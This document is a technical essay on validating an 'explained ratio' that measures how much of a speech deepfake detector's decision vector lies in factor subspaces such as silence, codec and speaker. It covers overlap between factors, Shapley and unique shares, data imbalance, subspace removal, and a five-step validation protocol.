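A factor with two labels would exceed a per-rank ratio of 4% by chance about once in six draws, so that ratio would be unremarkable. For a factor with 16 labels, the same ratio would be far above what chance would produce.

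When the directions are unequal, even the expected values differ. Suppose one dominant direction captures 10% of the decision vector's squared length, and every other direction captures 0.1%. A two-label factor whose contrast happens to follow the dominant direction has a per-rank ratio of 10%. A 15-dimensional factor that contains the same direction and 14 others has a ratio of 11.4%, or 0.76% per rank. Both factors overlap with the decision mainly because they contain the dominant direction, but the first appears 13 times as important. Concept Energy shows a milder version of this in real data. Reducing the part-of-speech subspace from 15 directions to its leading few generally raised the score, because the leading directions carried more of the gradient than the later ones. A permutation test avoids the problem by comparing each factor with shuffled versions of itself, which have the same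 number of labels and go through the same calculation.

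## What happens when factors overlap?

The explained ratio is calculated separately for each factor. When two factor subspaces are at right angles, their ratios add up to the ratio for both together. Otherwise, the same part of the decision vector can count towards both ratios.

Suppose d = (0.9, 0.3, 0.316), which has length 1, and factors A and B have two labels each. The contrast for A points along (1, 0, 0), and the contrast for B points along (0.8, 0.6, 0). Both have a dot product of 0.9 with d, so each factor has a ratio of 0.9² = 81%. These ratios add up to 162%, but the two contrasts together span the plane of the first two axes, which contains only 0.81 + 0.09 = 90% of d's squared length. Each factor adds only 9 percentage points to what the other already explains.

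### Marginal, unique and shared parts

| Quantity | Calculation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal ratio | Explained ratio for one factor alone | 81% each |
| Joint ratio | Explained ratio for the label directions of both factors, stacked in one matrix | 90% |
| Unique ratio | Joint ratio minus the other factor's marginal ratio | 9% each |
| Shared part | Sum of the marginal ratios minus the joint ratio | 72% |

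The unique ratios and the shared part add up to the joint ratio (9 + 9 + 72 = 90), and the residual is the remaining 10%. In regression terms, a unique ratio is the rise in R-squared when that factor is added last. The shared part is a difference between numbers and doesn't correspond to a region of the space. The lines through (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0) meet only at the origin, so no direction belongs to both factors.

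The ratios that Xiao and colleagues publish are all marginal and divided by effective rank. For frozen XLSR on ASVspoof 2019, the seven available figures add up to 31.5%, but this doesn't mean that the other 68.5% of the decision vector lies outside all seven factors.

Some of the nine factors overlap by definition. One version of attack type labels each attack program, and the other groups the programs into kinds such as text-to-speech. The average for a kind is a weighted average of its programs' averages, so the contrasts between kinds lie inside the subspace for programs. This is exact for average activations and approximate for coverage. The kind of attack therefore has a unique ratio near zero once the programs are included, however high its marginal ratio. The same applies to vocoders if each program uses only one. Codec and transmission probably overlap too, since a telephone route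 often determines the codec. XLSR's ratio on ASVspoof 2021 LA is 1.6% for both, which could be largely the same overlap counted twice.

### When the shared part is negative

With the same two factors but d = (0, 1, 0), factor A is at right angles to d and explains nothing alone. Factor B alone explains 0.6² = 36%. Together they explain 100%, because d lies in the plane they span. The unique ratios are 64% for A and 100% for B, and the shared part is 0 + 36 − 100 = −64%.

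The contrast for B has a component along d and a larger component along A, which is orthogonal to d. Subtracting 0.8 times A's contrast removes the larger component and leaves (0, 0.6, 0), which points exactly along d. Statisticians call this suppression. *Synergy, suppression and immorality* (2015) describes a suppressor as a variable that is uncorrelated or nearly uncorrelated with the outcome but improves the prediction when combined with another variable.

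A unique ratio can therefore be larger than a marginal one, and A's 64% does not mean that the decision vector points 64% of the way towards A. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025), which compares neural networks with the human visual cortex, warns that suppression can inflate its estimates of unique variance for the same reason.

For two factors with one direction each, let p and q be their cosines with d, and let c be the cosine between them. The joint ratio is

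(p² + q² − 2pqc) / (1 − c²).

When c = 0, this is p² + q², and the marginal ratios add up. They can also add up by coincidence. With d = (0.8, −0.4, 0.447), A explains 64%, B explains 16%, and together they explain exactly 80%, although the cosine between them is still 0.8. A shared part of zero therefore doesn't show that two factors are at right angles, and showing that requires checking the cosine between their contrasts.

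### Dividing up the joint ratio

Readers usually want one number per factor, with the numbers adding up to the joint ratio. The most common method is to add the factors one at a time in every possible order, record how much the joint ratio rises with each addition, and average the rises for each factor. In the first example, A contributes 81% if it is added first and 9% if it is added second, so its average is 45%, as is B's.

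These averages are Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide a coalition's gains among its members. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban, 2026) traces their use in regression to a 1980 proposal by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold. Researchers in other fields rediscovered the method several times under names such as hierarchical partitioning and dominance analysis.

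The proposal attracted little attention at first, presumably because p variables require 2ᵖ regressions, or 1,024 for ten variables. For nine factors, the explained ratio requires only 512 small projections, which a computer can calculate almost instantly from the dot products among d and the label directions alone. Calculating every projection becomes impossible with hundreds of concepts, but the analyst can then average over a random sample of orders, as *Functional relevance based on the continuous Shapley value* (2024) reports for regression.

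The division is also arbitrary, which is the harder problem. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) gives an example in which the output equals one variable and a second variable has correlation ρ with it. The second variable receives a Shapley share of ρ²/2, although it isn't in the formula for the output. In another example, a variable with a coefficient of 0.001 receives a 20% share because its correlation with an important variable is 0.9.

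They prefer a proportional rule, which gives the second of these variables a share of 0.00005%. With two factors, this rule divides the joint ratio in proportion to the unique ratios. Rane and colleagues use a third convention in ICON, their method for dividing the variance of a layer's activations among concepts. The strongest contributor receives everything it shares with weaker ones. The table applies all of these rules to the explained ratio, with the shares for A and B in percent:

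| Rule | d = (0.9, 0.3, 0.316) | d = (0, 1, 0) | d = (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 81 / 81 | 0 / 36 | 100 / 64 |
| Unique | 9 / 9 | 64 / 100 | 36 / 0 |
| Shapley | 45 / 45 | 32 / 68 | 68 / 32 |
| Proportional | 45 / 45 | 39 / 61 | 100 / 0 |
| Strongest first | 81 / 9 or 9 / 81 | 64 / 36 | 100 / 0 |

In the last column, d points exactly along A, and the proportional and strongest-first rules sensibly give B nothing. But in the middle column, where A is at right angles to d, both rules give A more than Shapley averaging does. In the first column, the factors tie for strongest, so under the strongest-first rule a tiny change in the data could swap the 81% and 9% shares.

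Shapley shares also depend on which factors the analyst lists. If a list contains the same factor twice, the two copies split its share, so including both versions of attack type and the vocoder would probably make each look less important.

Rane and colleagues tested several conventions on simulated images, where they could determine each concept's true importance by changing the image generator. They scored each method's error from 0 (exact) to 1 (complete disagreement). In the layer before the output, ICON's error was 0.22, and the next best method, based on unique shares, scored 0.39. Marginal shares for irrelevant concepts grew 8- to 16-fold when the correlation with a relevant concept rose from 0 to 0.6, while ICON's hardly changed. At the output, which is a single number, unique shares did slightly better than ICON (0.14 against 0.15).

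This result partly reflects the simulation's design. Of the 100 concepts, 60 had no effect of their own and were imperfect copies of a relevant concept, which favours a strongest-first rule. For the explained ratio, it seems better to report the marginal, unique and joint ratios without dividing the shared part among the factors.

### Variance partitioning in an image generator

A study of diffusion transformers, which generate images from text, shows how the marginal and unique parts work on real activations. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, used prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". A language model called T5 turns each word of the prompt into a vector of 4,096 numbers, which also reflects the other words. The study examined the vector for the second shape ("circle" in this prompt) and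 measured how much of its variance across prompts each property accounts for:

| Property | Marginal | Unique |
|---|---|---|
| Second shape | 51.4% | 37.5% |
| First shape | 18.9% | 5.0% |
| Spatial relation | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Colour of second shape | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| *All four together* | 73.2% | |

The marginal figures add up to 87.1%, which is 13.9 points too high. All the excess comes from the two shapes, whose marginal figures are each 13.9 points above their unique ones. The spatial relation and the colour share nothing with the other properties.

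The two shape factors overlap because the two objects in a prompt always have different shapes. If the first is a triangle, the second must be a circle or a square, so knowing one gives some information about the other. This rule alone can account for almost the whole overlap. If all six ordered pairs of shapes are equally common and the effects of the two words are at right angles, the shared part is a third of the sum of the unique parts, or (37.5 + 5.0)/3 = 14.2%.

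The image generator then passes the vector through its own small network. Afterwards, the unique parts are 14.9% and 7.2%, so the rule would give a shared part of 7.4%, but it is only about 2%. The effects of the two words can no longer be at right angles. A triangle in first place must shift the vector partly in the same direction as a triangle in second place, which offsets most of the overlap that the prompts create. The shared part is therefore small even though the effects overlap inside the network.

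These percentages divide up the variation in a word's representation, whereas the explained ratio divides up a single decision vector. In both cases, the marginal and unique parts are calculated the same way, and it is equally hard to separate the network's contribution from the data's.

### Overlap that comes from the data

Two contrasts can overlap even if the network represents the class and the factor at right angles. Suppose half of the recordings are fake, and 80% of the fake recordings but only 20% of the genuine ones were MP3-compressed. Being fake shifts the average activations by (1, 0), and compression shifts them by (0, 1).

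The average fake differs from the average genuine recording by the full effect of being fake and by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the effect of compression. The decision vector is therefore (1, 0.6). In the same way, 80% of the compressed recordings and 20% of the others are fakes, so the compression contrast is (0.6, 1). The explained ratio is

(0.6 + 0.6)² / (1.36 × 1.36) ≈ 78%,

although the true effects do not overlap at all. Much smaller imbalances also matter:

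| Fakes with the property | Genuine recordings with the property | Explained ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 47% | 1.4% |
| 55% | 45% | 3.9% |
| 60% | 40% | 15% |
| 70% | 30% | 48% |
| 80% | 20% | 78% |

These figures assume that the two effects are equally long, which is the mildest case. If compression shifted the activations three times as far as being fake does, or only a third as far, the 60/40 split would give 33%. If the network did not respond to compression at all, the compression contrast would contain only the effect of being fake, and the ratio would be 100%, apart from sampling noise. Dividing the contrast by its length hides how short it is, so a report should also give its original length.

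#### Balancing

The remedy is to balance the property within each class. The analyst computes four averages (fake and compressed, fake and uncompressed, genuine and compressed, genuine and uncompressed) and gives them equal weight. In the example, the averages are (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The decision vector becomes (1, 0), the compression contrast becomes (0, 1), and the ratio falls to 0. The analyst doesn't have to discard any recordings, but each group needs enough of them.

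Any overlap that remains after balancing comes from the network or from another property. If compression truly shifted the activations by (0.6, 0.8), the balanced ratio would be 36%, compared with 94% without balancing. Balancing the recordings used for the analysis does not remove the overlap that the network learned from unbalanced training data, which is the overlap the analyst wants to measure.

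Balancing the *training* data instead tests how well a network can do without the correlation. Rane and colleagues trained a network to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans, with 60.0% accuracy against 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the network's final layer mainly to the person's sex. When they retrained the network on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%.

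Correlation between two labelled factors distorts their joint ratio less than their individual ratios. If the factors' effects are additive, each unbalanced contrast is a weighted sum of the balanced contrasts, so the unbalanced and balanced pairs span the same plane. The joint ratio therefore stays the same for a given decision vector, and only its division between the factors changes.

An analyst could instead force the contrasts to be nearly orthogonal. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found that directions for "beard" and "necktie" were similar in networks that process celebrity photographs, because both often occur in pictures of men. They added a penalty that made the concept directions nearly orthogonal, and the directions still separated images with and without each concept almost as well. The researchers note that too strong a penalty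 would probably produce random orthogonal directions. The penalty would make the marginal ratios add up, but it would also remove any overlap that the network really has, which is a problem when the aim is to measure overlap.

#### How unbalanced the speech benchmarks are

Overlap between factors can be checked without a network. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) measured eleven acoustic properties of each recording and compared their distributions in genuine and fake speech. In ASVspoof 2019, properties of the non-speech parts separated the classes strongly in both the training and the evaluation data. The separation was weaker in the 2021 evaluation data and nearly absent in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation data. It also varied widely between attacks, so silence and attack type are correlated among the fakes.

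One of their results counts against Xiao and colleagues' explanation that the diversity of ASVspoof 5 breaks the link between signal properties and the labels. Adding the ASVspoof 5 training data to the 2019 training data made the non-speech properties separate the classes more strongly. The organisers had trimmed the silences only from the evaluation recordings. If models trained on ASVspoof 5 overlap less with silence, it is probably not because silence is unrelated to the labels in their training data.

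Detectors can learn such correlations thoroughly. *Beyond Silence* (2024) reports an equal error rate of 0% when MP3 compression was applied only to the genuine recordings, in both training and test data. When the test data had compression on the fakes instead, the rate exceeded 99%. A high ratio for codec on such data would correctly describe this detector, but an unbalanced calculation could give a similar ratio for a detector that ignores compression. Telling the two detectors apart requires balancing or an intervention.

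### What the token counts control for

The coverage vectors are already partly balanced because Xiao and colleagues keep separate counts for each token, which cancels most differences in how common a sound is.

The protection also covers factors that the tokens distinguish. Most frames with a token typical of silence are presumably silent in both classes, so comparing the classes within that token largely holds silence constant. The same applies to the distinction between harmonic and noisy sounds. The protection is incomplete because one token can cover both the silence at the end of a recording and a pause in the middle, and the silence factor labels the pause as speech.

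The tokens offer almost no protection against overlap from factors that belong to a whole recording, such as speaker, gender, codec, transmission and recording conditions. If 80% of the fakes and 20% of the genuine recordings are compressed, so are roughly the same percentages of the frames for each vowel, and the effect of compression enters the decision vector through every token. An analyst could extend the method by counting separately for each combination of class and codec, for example, and averaging the results with equal weight, but the smaller groups would make the coverage values noisier.

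Gender is probably the least affected of these factors in the published results. Its ratios for the frozen models are at most 1.4%, about what a 53/47 split would produce in the simple example. The imbalance could still be larger if a real overlap in the opposite direction cancelled it.

### Factors that nobody labelled

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that part of a factor's ratio may come from a correlated factor, and suggest adding more factors in future work. More factors would help only if the analyst uses them together, because a factor's marginal ratio depends on that factor alone and doesn't change when ratios for others are calculated.

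Suppose the decision vector is (0, 1) and points entirely along the effect of room noise, an unlabelled factor. Silence has an effect of (1, 0), at right angles to the decision vector. If noise is present in 80% of the recordings with a long silence and 20% of the others, the silence contrast is (1, 0.6). Silence then has a ratio of 26% and the residual is 74%, although none of the decision vector comes from silence itself. An unlabelled factor can therefore raise the ratio of a labelled one and shrink the residual. With the opposite correlation or a different decision vector, it could lower the ratio.

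If someone also labels the noise, its contrast is (0.6, 1), with a ratio of 74%, and the joint ratio rises to 100%. The marginal and unique ratios for silence both remain 26%, because each contrast still mixes the two effects. Only balancing silence and noise against each other gives the correct figures, 0% for silence and 100% for noise.

An unlabelled factor that is uncorrelated with the labelled ones and at right angles to them stays in the residual. The residual must be calculated from the joint projection, because subtracting the marginal ratios from 100% can give a negative number (−62% in the first example). Adding factors never lengthens the residual, so a small residual may mean only that the labelled factors span many dimensions. It therefore has to be compared with the residual for the same number of shuffled factors.

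A large residual can also have several causes. Rane and colleagues found that 30 concepts, together with a person's actual age, left about 22% of the variance in a network's age estimates unexplained. They point out that this remainder reflects both concepts missing from the list and concepts that the network encodes non-linearly, and that their method cannot yet separate the two. The residual of a decision vector has the same ambiguity.

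## Does a high ratio show that the model uses the factor?

A high ratio means the decision vector lies mostly inside the factor's subspace. The factor's effect on the detector's output also depends on how much the activations vary inside that subspace, and on how the rest of the network responds when the activations change.

### A share of the vector and a share of the output

Suppose a linear detector has the weight vector d = (0.8, 0.6), and the factor's subspace is the first axis. The explained ratio is 0.8² = 64%. Suppose also that the two activations are uncorrelated across recordings, with variances of 1 and 16. The variance of the score is then

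0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 16 = 6.4,

and the first axis produces 0.64/6.4 = 10% of it. The two shares would agree if both activations had the same variance.

In general, let w be the weight vector, Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, P the projection onto the factor subspace and R = I − P the projection onto everything outside it. Then

Var(score) = wᵀPΣPw + wᵀRΣRw + 2wᵀPΣRw.

The first term comes from inside the subspace, the second from outside, and the third from the correlation between the two. If the activations in the example have a covariance of −2, the third term is 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × (−2) = −1.92 and the total falls to 4.48. The three terms are then 14%, 129% and −43% of the total.

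Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *FINDR*, designed a credit-risk model in which the cross term is zero. The model adds a linear formula to the output of a neural network, after removing from the network's internal features everything that a linear function of the applicant's data could predict. The two parts are therefore uncorrelated across the sample, and their variances sum to the total variance. The Explained Variability Ratio is the linear part's share of that total. In simulations it averaged at least 0.98 when the true relationship was linear, and about 0.44 to 0.56 when it also included curves and interactions. Medina-Olivares and colleagues also count how often the linear part alone would lead to a different decision, because variation far from the threshold doesn't change decisions.

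Their parts are orthogonal across applicants, whereas the explained ratio uses directions that are perpendicular in activation space. Activations along perpendicular directions can still be strongly correlated, so making the residual perpendicular does not remove the cross term.

An axis's share of the score's variance also doesn't measure how well it separates the classes. Suppose the first activation is 1 for every fake and −1 for every genuine recording, with equal numbers of each, and the second is normally distributed noise. The first axis still produces only 10% of the score's variance, but it accounts for the whole difference between the classes' average scores. Removing it would raise the equal error rate from 37% to 50%.

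On the other hand, the activations inside a factor's subspace may vary mostly for reasons unrelated to the factor. If half of the recordings contain a long silence, and a long silence raises the first activation by 1, silence accounts for a quarter of that activation's variance but only 2.5% of the score's variance. ICON, the method that Rane and colleagues use to divide variance among labelled concepts, avoids this problem because an analyst can apply it directly to the score.

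The ratio also ignores the lengths of the vectors, which can matter more than the angles. *Concept bottleneck models* score a list of named properties and predict a class from those scores. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) splits each property's score into the lengths of two vectors and the cosine between them. In standard models of this kind, almost all the variance in the scores came from the lengths.

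### Removing a subspace

An analyst can test whether the network depends on the factor by removing the factor's subspace and running the remaining layers on the result. One way is to replace each activation vector a with a − P(a − m), where m is the average activation vector over all recordings. This gives every recording the same component inside the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. Many studies use a − Pa instead, which sets the component to zero. With a linear detector, the two methods give scores that differ by the same constant for every recording. If later layers are non-linear, the choice of method can matter more, because zero may be far from any value that the network normally produces.

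*The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how language models represent the correctness of answers, distinguishes removing a subspace from steering, which adds a direction to the activations. Steering tests whether moving along the direction changes the output, and removal tests whether the subspace is necessary. Moving the activations along the silence direction can change a detector's output even if removing that direction would hardly affect how it classifies ordinary recordings.

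#### The factor may survive elsewhere

Even if removing the subspace changes nothing, the detector may still be using the factor through the remaining activations. For classification, removing the subspace that best encodes a concept does not necessarily erase the concept.

Two erasure methods made this clear. INLP trains a linear classifier to detect a concept, removes the direction of its weights, and repeats this on what is left. RLACE trains a projection and a classifier against each other, so the projection learns to remove whatever would help the classifier. RLACE came from an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal, but INLP turned out not to be optimal for classification.

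The earlier silence example, in which two activations separate silence from speech by the same amount but one is noisier, shows how this happens. With normal distributions and equal numbers of silent and speech frames, the accuracy of detecting silence is:

| Direction | Using only this direction | After removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights, (4, 1) | 87% | 65% |
| Class contrast, (1, 1) | 81% | 50% |

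The classifier gives more weight to the less noisy activation, so removing the classifier's direction leaves part of the class difference. For some other goals, the best subspace to keep is also the best one to remove. For example, removing the plane that contains the most variance leaves the least variance.

Studies of language models have found a similar gap between detecting a property and changing the output. *Centered Ablation* (2026) reports that the direction that best distinguished the classes was the least effective one to remove. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compared several directions in Llama-3.1-70B, including a probe's weights and a difference of averages, and concluded that the direction that most affects the output need not be the one that best separates the classes.

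Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer an explanation. They added directions for 50 concepts to the activations of four language models and measured how much the probability of words expressing each concept rose. For a small addition, the change is approximately the product of three quantities:

- *Capacity* is how strongly the addition changes the model's output scores at all.
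- *Responsiveness* is how much room the context leaves for the concept's words to become more likely.
- *Alignment* is the correlation between the changes in the output scores and the words that express the concept.

Low capacity reduced the effect by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it. Sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the dimensions, and these directions changed with the context. Differences between class averages had 26% more capacity than probes, which is another reason to prefer them for the factor subspace.

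For a detector with two classes, the formula becomes much simpler. If p is the probability of "spoofed", g the gradient of the score (in log-odds) and v the addition, the probability changes by about

p(1 − p)(g · v).

When p = 0.5, the first part, p(1 − p), is 0.25. When p = 0.99, it is 0.0099, so the same addition changes the probability only about 1/25 as much. A detector that is confident about nearly every recording could therefore seem not to depend on any factor. It is better to measure changes in the score before it is converted to a probability.

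#### Removal can create a dependence

Removing a subspace also removes anything else that lies in it. In the earlier example of an unlabelled factor, silence shifts the activations by (1, 0) and room noise shifts them by (0, 1). The detector's weights are (0, 1), so it responds only to noise. The silence contrast still has an explained ratio of 26%, because it is (1, 0.6) and so includes part of the noise shift.

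Removing this contrast has the same effect as changing the detector's weights to (−0.44, 0.74). The detector then responds less to noise, and a long silence lowers the score by 0.44, although it had no effect before. Changing the length of the silence in the recordings while keeping the noise constant would show that the original detector did not rely on silence. An analyst who saw the scores change after the contrast was removed might wrongly conclude that it did.

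Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, raise related objections to tests that delete concepts from image classifiers. Setting a concept to a fixed value may not delete it completely and may disturb other concepts. It can also produce unrealistic activations, and how the network behaves on these may have little to do with how it behaves on real data. They cite researchers who altered a model's responses to unrealistic inputs to hide its dependence on undesirable features.

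#### Later layers can hide or exaggerate a contribution

The order of removal matters if the score is not a simple sum. Suppose a detector's score is s + t, capped at 1, where s is 1 if a recording has a cue from silence and t is 1 if it has a trace of synthesis. A recording with both cues scores 1. Removing only one leaves the score at 1, so a removal test would attribute none of the score to either cue. Adding one cue to a recording with neither raises the score from 0 to 1, so an insertion test would attribute the entire score to each cue.

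*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) proves that such disagreements disappear when the path from the concepts to the output is linear, apart from a constant. Insertion, removal and multiplying by the gradient then give the same contributions, which add up to the output reconstructed from the concepts. For smooth non-linear functions, the paper bounds the error in terms of the function's curvature. A removal test on a detector's last linear layer is therefore easier to interpret than one on an early layer, where it is worth removing factors in pairs as well as one at a time.

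### How much does the choice of subspace matter?

Any large enough change to the activations can alter the output, so a removal test needs a control. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) estimated two-dimensional subspaces for related behaviours in language models, removed them one at a time, and measured the change in the gap between the log-probabilities of two fixed answers. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, removing the estimated subspaces changed this gap 147, 198 and 319 times as much as removing random two-dimensional subspaces.

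These figures show that removing two random dimensions is not enough to produce the effect, but the control is weak. In a space of about 4,000 dimensions, a random plane contains on average 0.05% of an activation vector's squared length, so removing it changes very little. The learned planes probably contain much more, because they follow the directions in which contrasting prompts differ most. A fairer control would remove the same amount of variance as well as the same number of dimensions.

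Sharma and colleagues also tested whether geometry predicts the size of the effects. They measured the overlap between two subspaces as the average squared cosine of the principal angles, which are the angles between the subspaces' closest pairs of directions. If one subspace is a single line, the overlap equals the explained ratio. Before measuring overlap, they removed the two directions most closely related to the decision, because otherwise nearly all the subspaces looked alike.

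Overlap alone was a poor predictor, since some pairs of behaviours with high overlap barely affected each other and some with low overlap had strong effects. The largest effects occurred mainly when two behaviours overlapped and the removed subspace was also close to the decision-related directions. In larger models, the correlation between overlap and effect was about 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 for Gemma-3-27B, while Mistral-Small-24B showed a different pattern.

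One reason is that overlap is symmetric, but the effects often were not. Removing the subspace for behaviour A could change B a lot even if removing B's hardly changed A. The method may also have weakened the relationship, because the intervention removed decision-related directions that the overlap calculation had left out. The result is partly encouraging for the explained ratio, which measures alignment with a decision vector, because alignment with the decision did matter. However, this study identified decision directions by their correlation with the model's output, whereas Xiao and colleagues derive their decision vector from the true labels.

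Even when alignment predicts an effect, the relationship need not be proportional. *SteerCheck* (2026) compared a steering direction in a language model with 960 alternatives, each scaled to change the output probabilities by the same overall amount. Random directions nearly orthogonal to the original had 26.5% of its effect. Directions with a cosine of 0.30 with the original had about 70%, although the squared cosine is 0.09. The scaling explains part of this, because it amplifies directions with little influence more. *SteerCheck* describes the relationship as observational because the alternatives differed in more than their alignment.

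### Evidence from speech detectors

#### Trimming the silence

Xiao and colleagues support their silence factor with a result from Müller and colleagues, in which trimming silence raised the equal error rate from 3.6% to 15.5% for RawNet2, a detector that works directly on the sound wave. Müller and colleagues trained RawNet2 once with the original recordings and once with trimmed ones. The result therefore shows that the ASVspoof 2019 task is harder without silence, but not how much the detector trained with the original recordings depended on silence.

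Müller and colleagues also tested dependence more directly in the same paper. They trained an LSTM, a network that processes a recording step by step, on recordings with their silences intact. Its error rate rose from 7.35% on the original test recordings to 35.32% when the silences were trimmed.

Some of this increase could come from the trimmed recordings being unlike the training data. LSTMs trained and tested on trimmed recordings had an error of 27.28%, so removing the silence raises the error by about 20 percentage points even when the network is trained without it. The other 8 points may come from the unfamiliar recordings, or from networks trained with silence not learning other cues.

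Error rates for three networks, including an LSTM, also rose from 5.9–8.3% to 19.1–24.7% when the networks received a random 2.4-second slice of each untrimmed recording. A slice usually cuts off the silence at one or both ends, but it also removes speech, so this experiment cannot isolate the effect of the silence's length.

None of these detectors used XLSR or HuBERT, so the results cannot confirm the ratios for those models, but they do suggest a test. On ASVspoof 2019, the per-rank ratio for silence is 30.0% for XLSR and 28.0% for HuBERT after fine-tuning on that dataset, and 18.6% and 18.9% after fine-tuning on ASVspoof 5. If the ratio tracks how much a detector depends on silence, trimming silence from the test recordings should shift scores more for the two detectors fine-tuned on ASVspoof 2019, relative to the normal spread of each detector's scores. Equal shifts in all four detectors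 would be evidence that it does not.

#### Removing the speaker

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SNAP*, removed a factor subspace to build a better detector. They took activations from two layers of the speech model WavLM-Large, averaged them for each speaker, and found the five directions along which these averages varied most. They projected every recording onto the space outside these directions, then trained a logistic regression with 2,049 parameters on ASVspoof 2019. The table compares its equal error rates with those of a logistic regression on WavLM's last layer, with no speaker directions removed:

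| Test set | WavLM, last layer | SNAP |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 2.62% | 0.35% |
| ASVspoof 2021 LA | 20.02% | 9.46% |
| ASVspoof 2021 DF | 8.38% | 5.42% |
| In-the-Wild | 22.22% | 15.39% |

The improvement is large, but it may not come from removing the speaker directions. SNAP uses layers 8 and 22, which Jung and colleagues chose because they worked well together in preliminary tests, while the comparison detector uses only the last layer. To isolate the effect of removal, one would train a detector on layers 8 and 22 with nothing removed, and another on the same layers with five other directions of similar variance removed.

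Five directions are also unlikely to contain everything about a speaker's identity, since Naowarat and colleagues needed hundreds in HuBERT.

Jung and colleagues also trained a new classifier after removing these directions. This tests whether a detector can do well without them, not whether an existing detector uses them, because a new classifier can compensate for what is missing by changing its weights. Measuring how much an existing detector depends on these directions requires keeping its weights fixed.

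### Do the explanations pass tests with random concepts?

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that the network performs. Showing that the named concepts can reproduce the network's predictions does not establish faithfulness, because random concepts can often reproduce them too.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain why high accuracy does not show that a concept's direction matches its name. Suppose a network's activations have thousands of coordinates but all lie in a 50-dimensional subspace. Projecting the activations onto 50 random directions will then almost certainly keep enough information to reconstruct them exactly. A classifier that receives these 50 numbers can undo the projection and make the original predictions, even if someone has labelled the numbers "wing colour" and "beak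 length".

Kumar and Ahuja used random concepts to test existing measures of faithfulness. They took an exact explanation from a network's own final layer, then randomised either the importance of each concept or the whole explanation. One measure trains a small network to recover the predictions from the concept scores. In one version, the small network reproduced the original network's top class in 97.6% of cases with completely random concepts, but in only 9% with the exact explanation. Another measure gave a perfect score even when the importances were random, because it didn't use them.

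Their own measure multiplies each concept's score by its stated importance, sums the results, and compares the total with the network's output for every class. A similar check for the explained ratio would calculate a partial score from the part of the weight vector inside the factor subspace and correlate it with the full score. In this section's first example, the correlation is only 0.32 although the ratio is 64%. This check needs no deletion, but it still cannot show which property of the recordings causes the variation inside the subspace.

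Other tests do intervene on the concepts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) keeps or removes the concepts that contribute most to each prediction, then compares the result with that of keeping or removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts. On a dataset of bird photographs, keeping only the top five concepts preserved the model's full accuracy of 76.46%. This shows that those five were sufficient, though others might have been too.

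*Why Fake?* (2026) tests concepts learned from deepfake detectors by copying the concept coefficients of one example into the representation of another and checking whether the prediction changes accordingly. The equivalent for a factor subspace is to replace the part of one recording's activations that lies inside the subspace with the corresponding part of another's. This avoids setting that part to an arbitrary value such as zero, although the resulting activations may still be unrealistic. Copying all the concepts together tests the set as a whole, so an analyst interested in silence would have to replace only the part inside the silence subspace.

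### A validation protocol

The steps below start with a case where the answer is known, then check how well the ratio works as a measurement, and finally test whether the model depends on the factor. The last step requires factor directions computed from average activations at a particular layer, rather than from coverage contrasts.

1. *Plant a shortcut.* Rane and colleagues trained ten skin-cancer classifiers on data in which between 0% and 90% of the melanoma pictures contained an artificial microscope lens. At the output, the lens's share of the importance that ICON assigned to the listed concepts rose from about 0% to 43%. For the classifier that had never seen the lens in training, its share stayed below 1% in the last two layers, even when the lens was strongly correlated with melanoma in the test images. For speech, one could add a faint hum to a varying proportion of the fakes and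 train a detector on each version. Adding the hum to individual test recordings then shows how much each detector's score depends on it. It would count against the ratio if it were high for a detector whose score ignores the hum, or failed to rise as the dependence increased. The ratio needs testing with both the class contrast and the detector's weight vector.

2. *Use held-out data.* The analyst estimates the decision vector and the factor subspace from different speakers and, where relevant, different attack programs. A ratio that collapses on new recordings reflects the sample used to estimate it. If the factor's labels come from another dataset, Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to distinguish the two datasets. The easier this is, the less reason there is to trust the factor's direction in the new data.

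3. *Compare with chance.* The real ratio should exceed almost all the ratios from shuffled labels. If it doesn't, there is no overlap to explain, and a later finding that the detector uses the factor would mean that the ratio had missed it.

4. *Balance the labels.* The analyst recalculates the ratio with the factor equally common among genuine and spoofed recordings. If the ratio disappears, it came from the composition of the test data and is not evidence about the network.

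5. *Change the input.* The analyst alters the factor in the recordings and measures the change in the score, without retraining the detector. For silence, trimming should be compared with cutting the same duration of speech, since any cut shortens the recording. A second version would give every recording the same length of silence while preserving its background noise, to separate length from sound. A high ratio combined with a negligible change in the score would count against reading the ratio as dependence. So would a low ratio combined with a large change. With several factors or detectors, the analyst can also check whether higher ratios go with larger changes.

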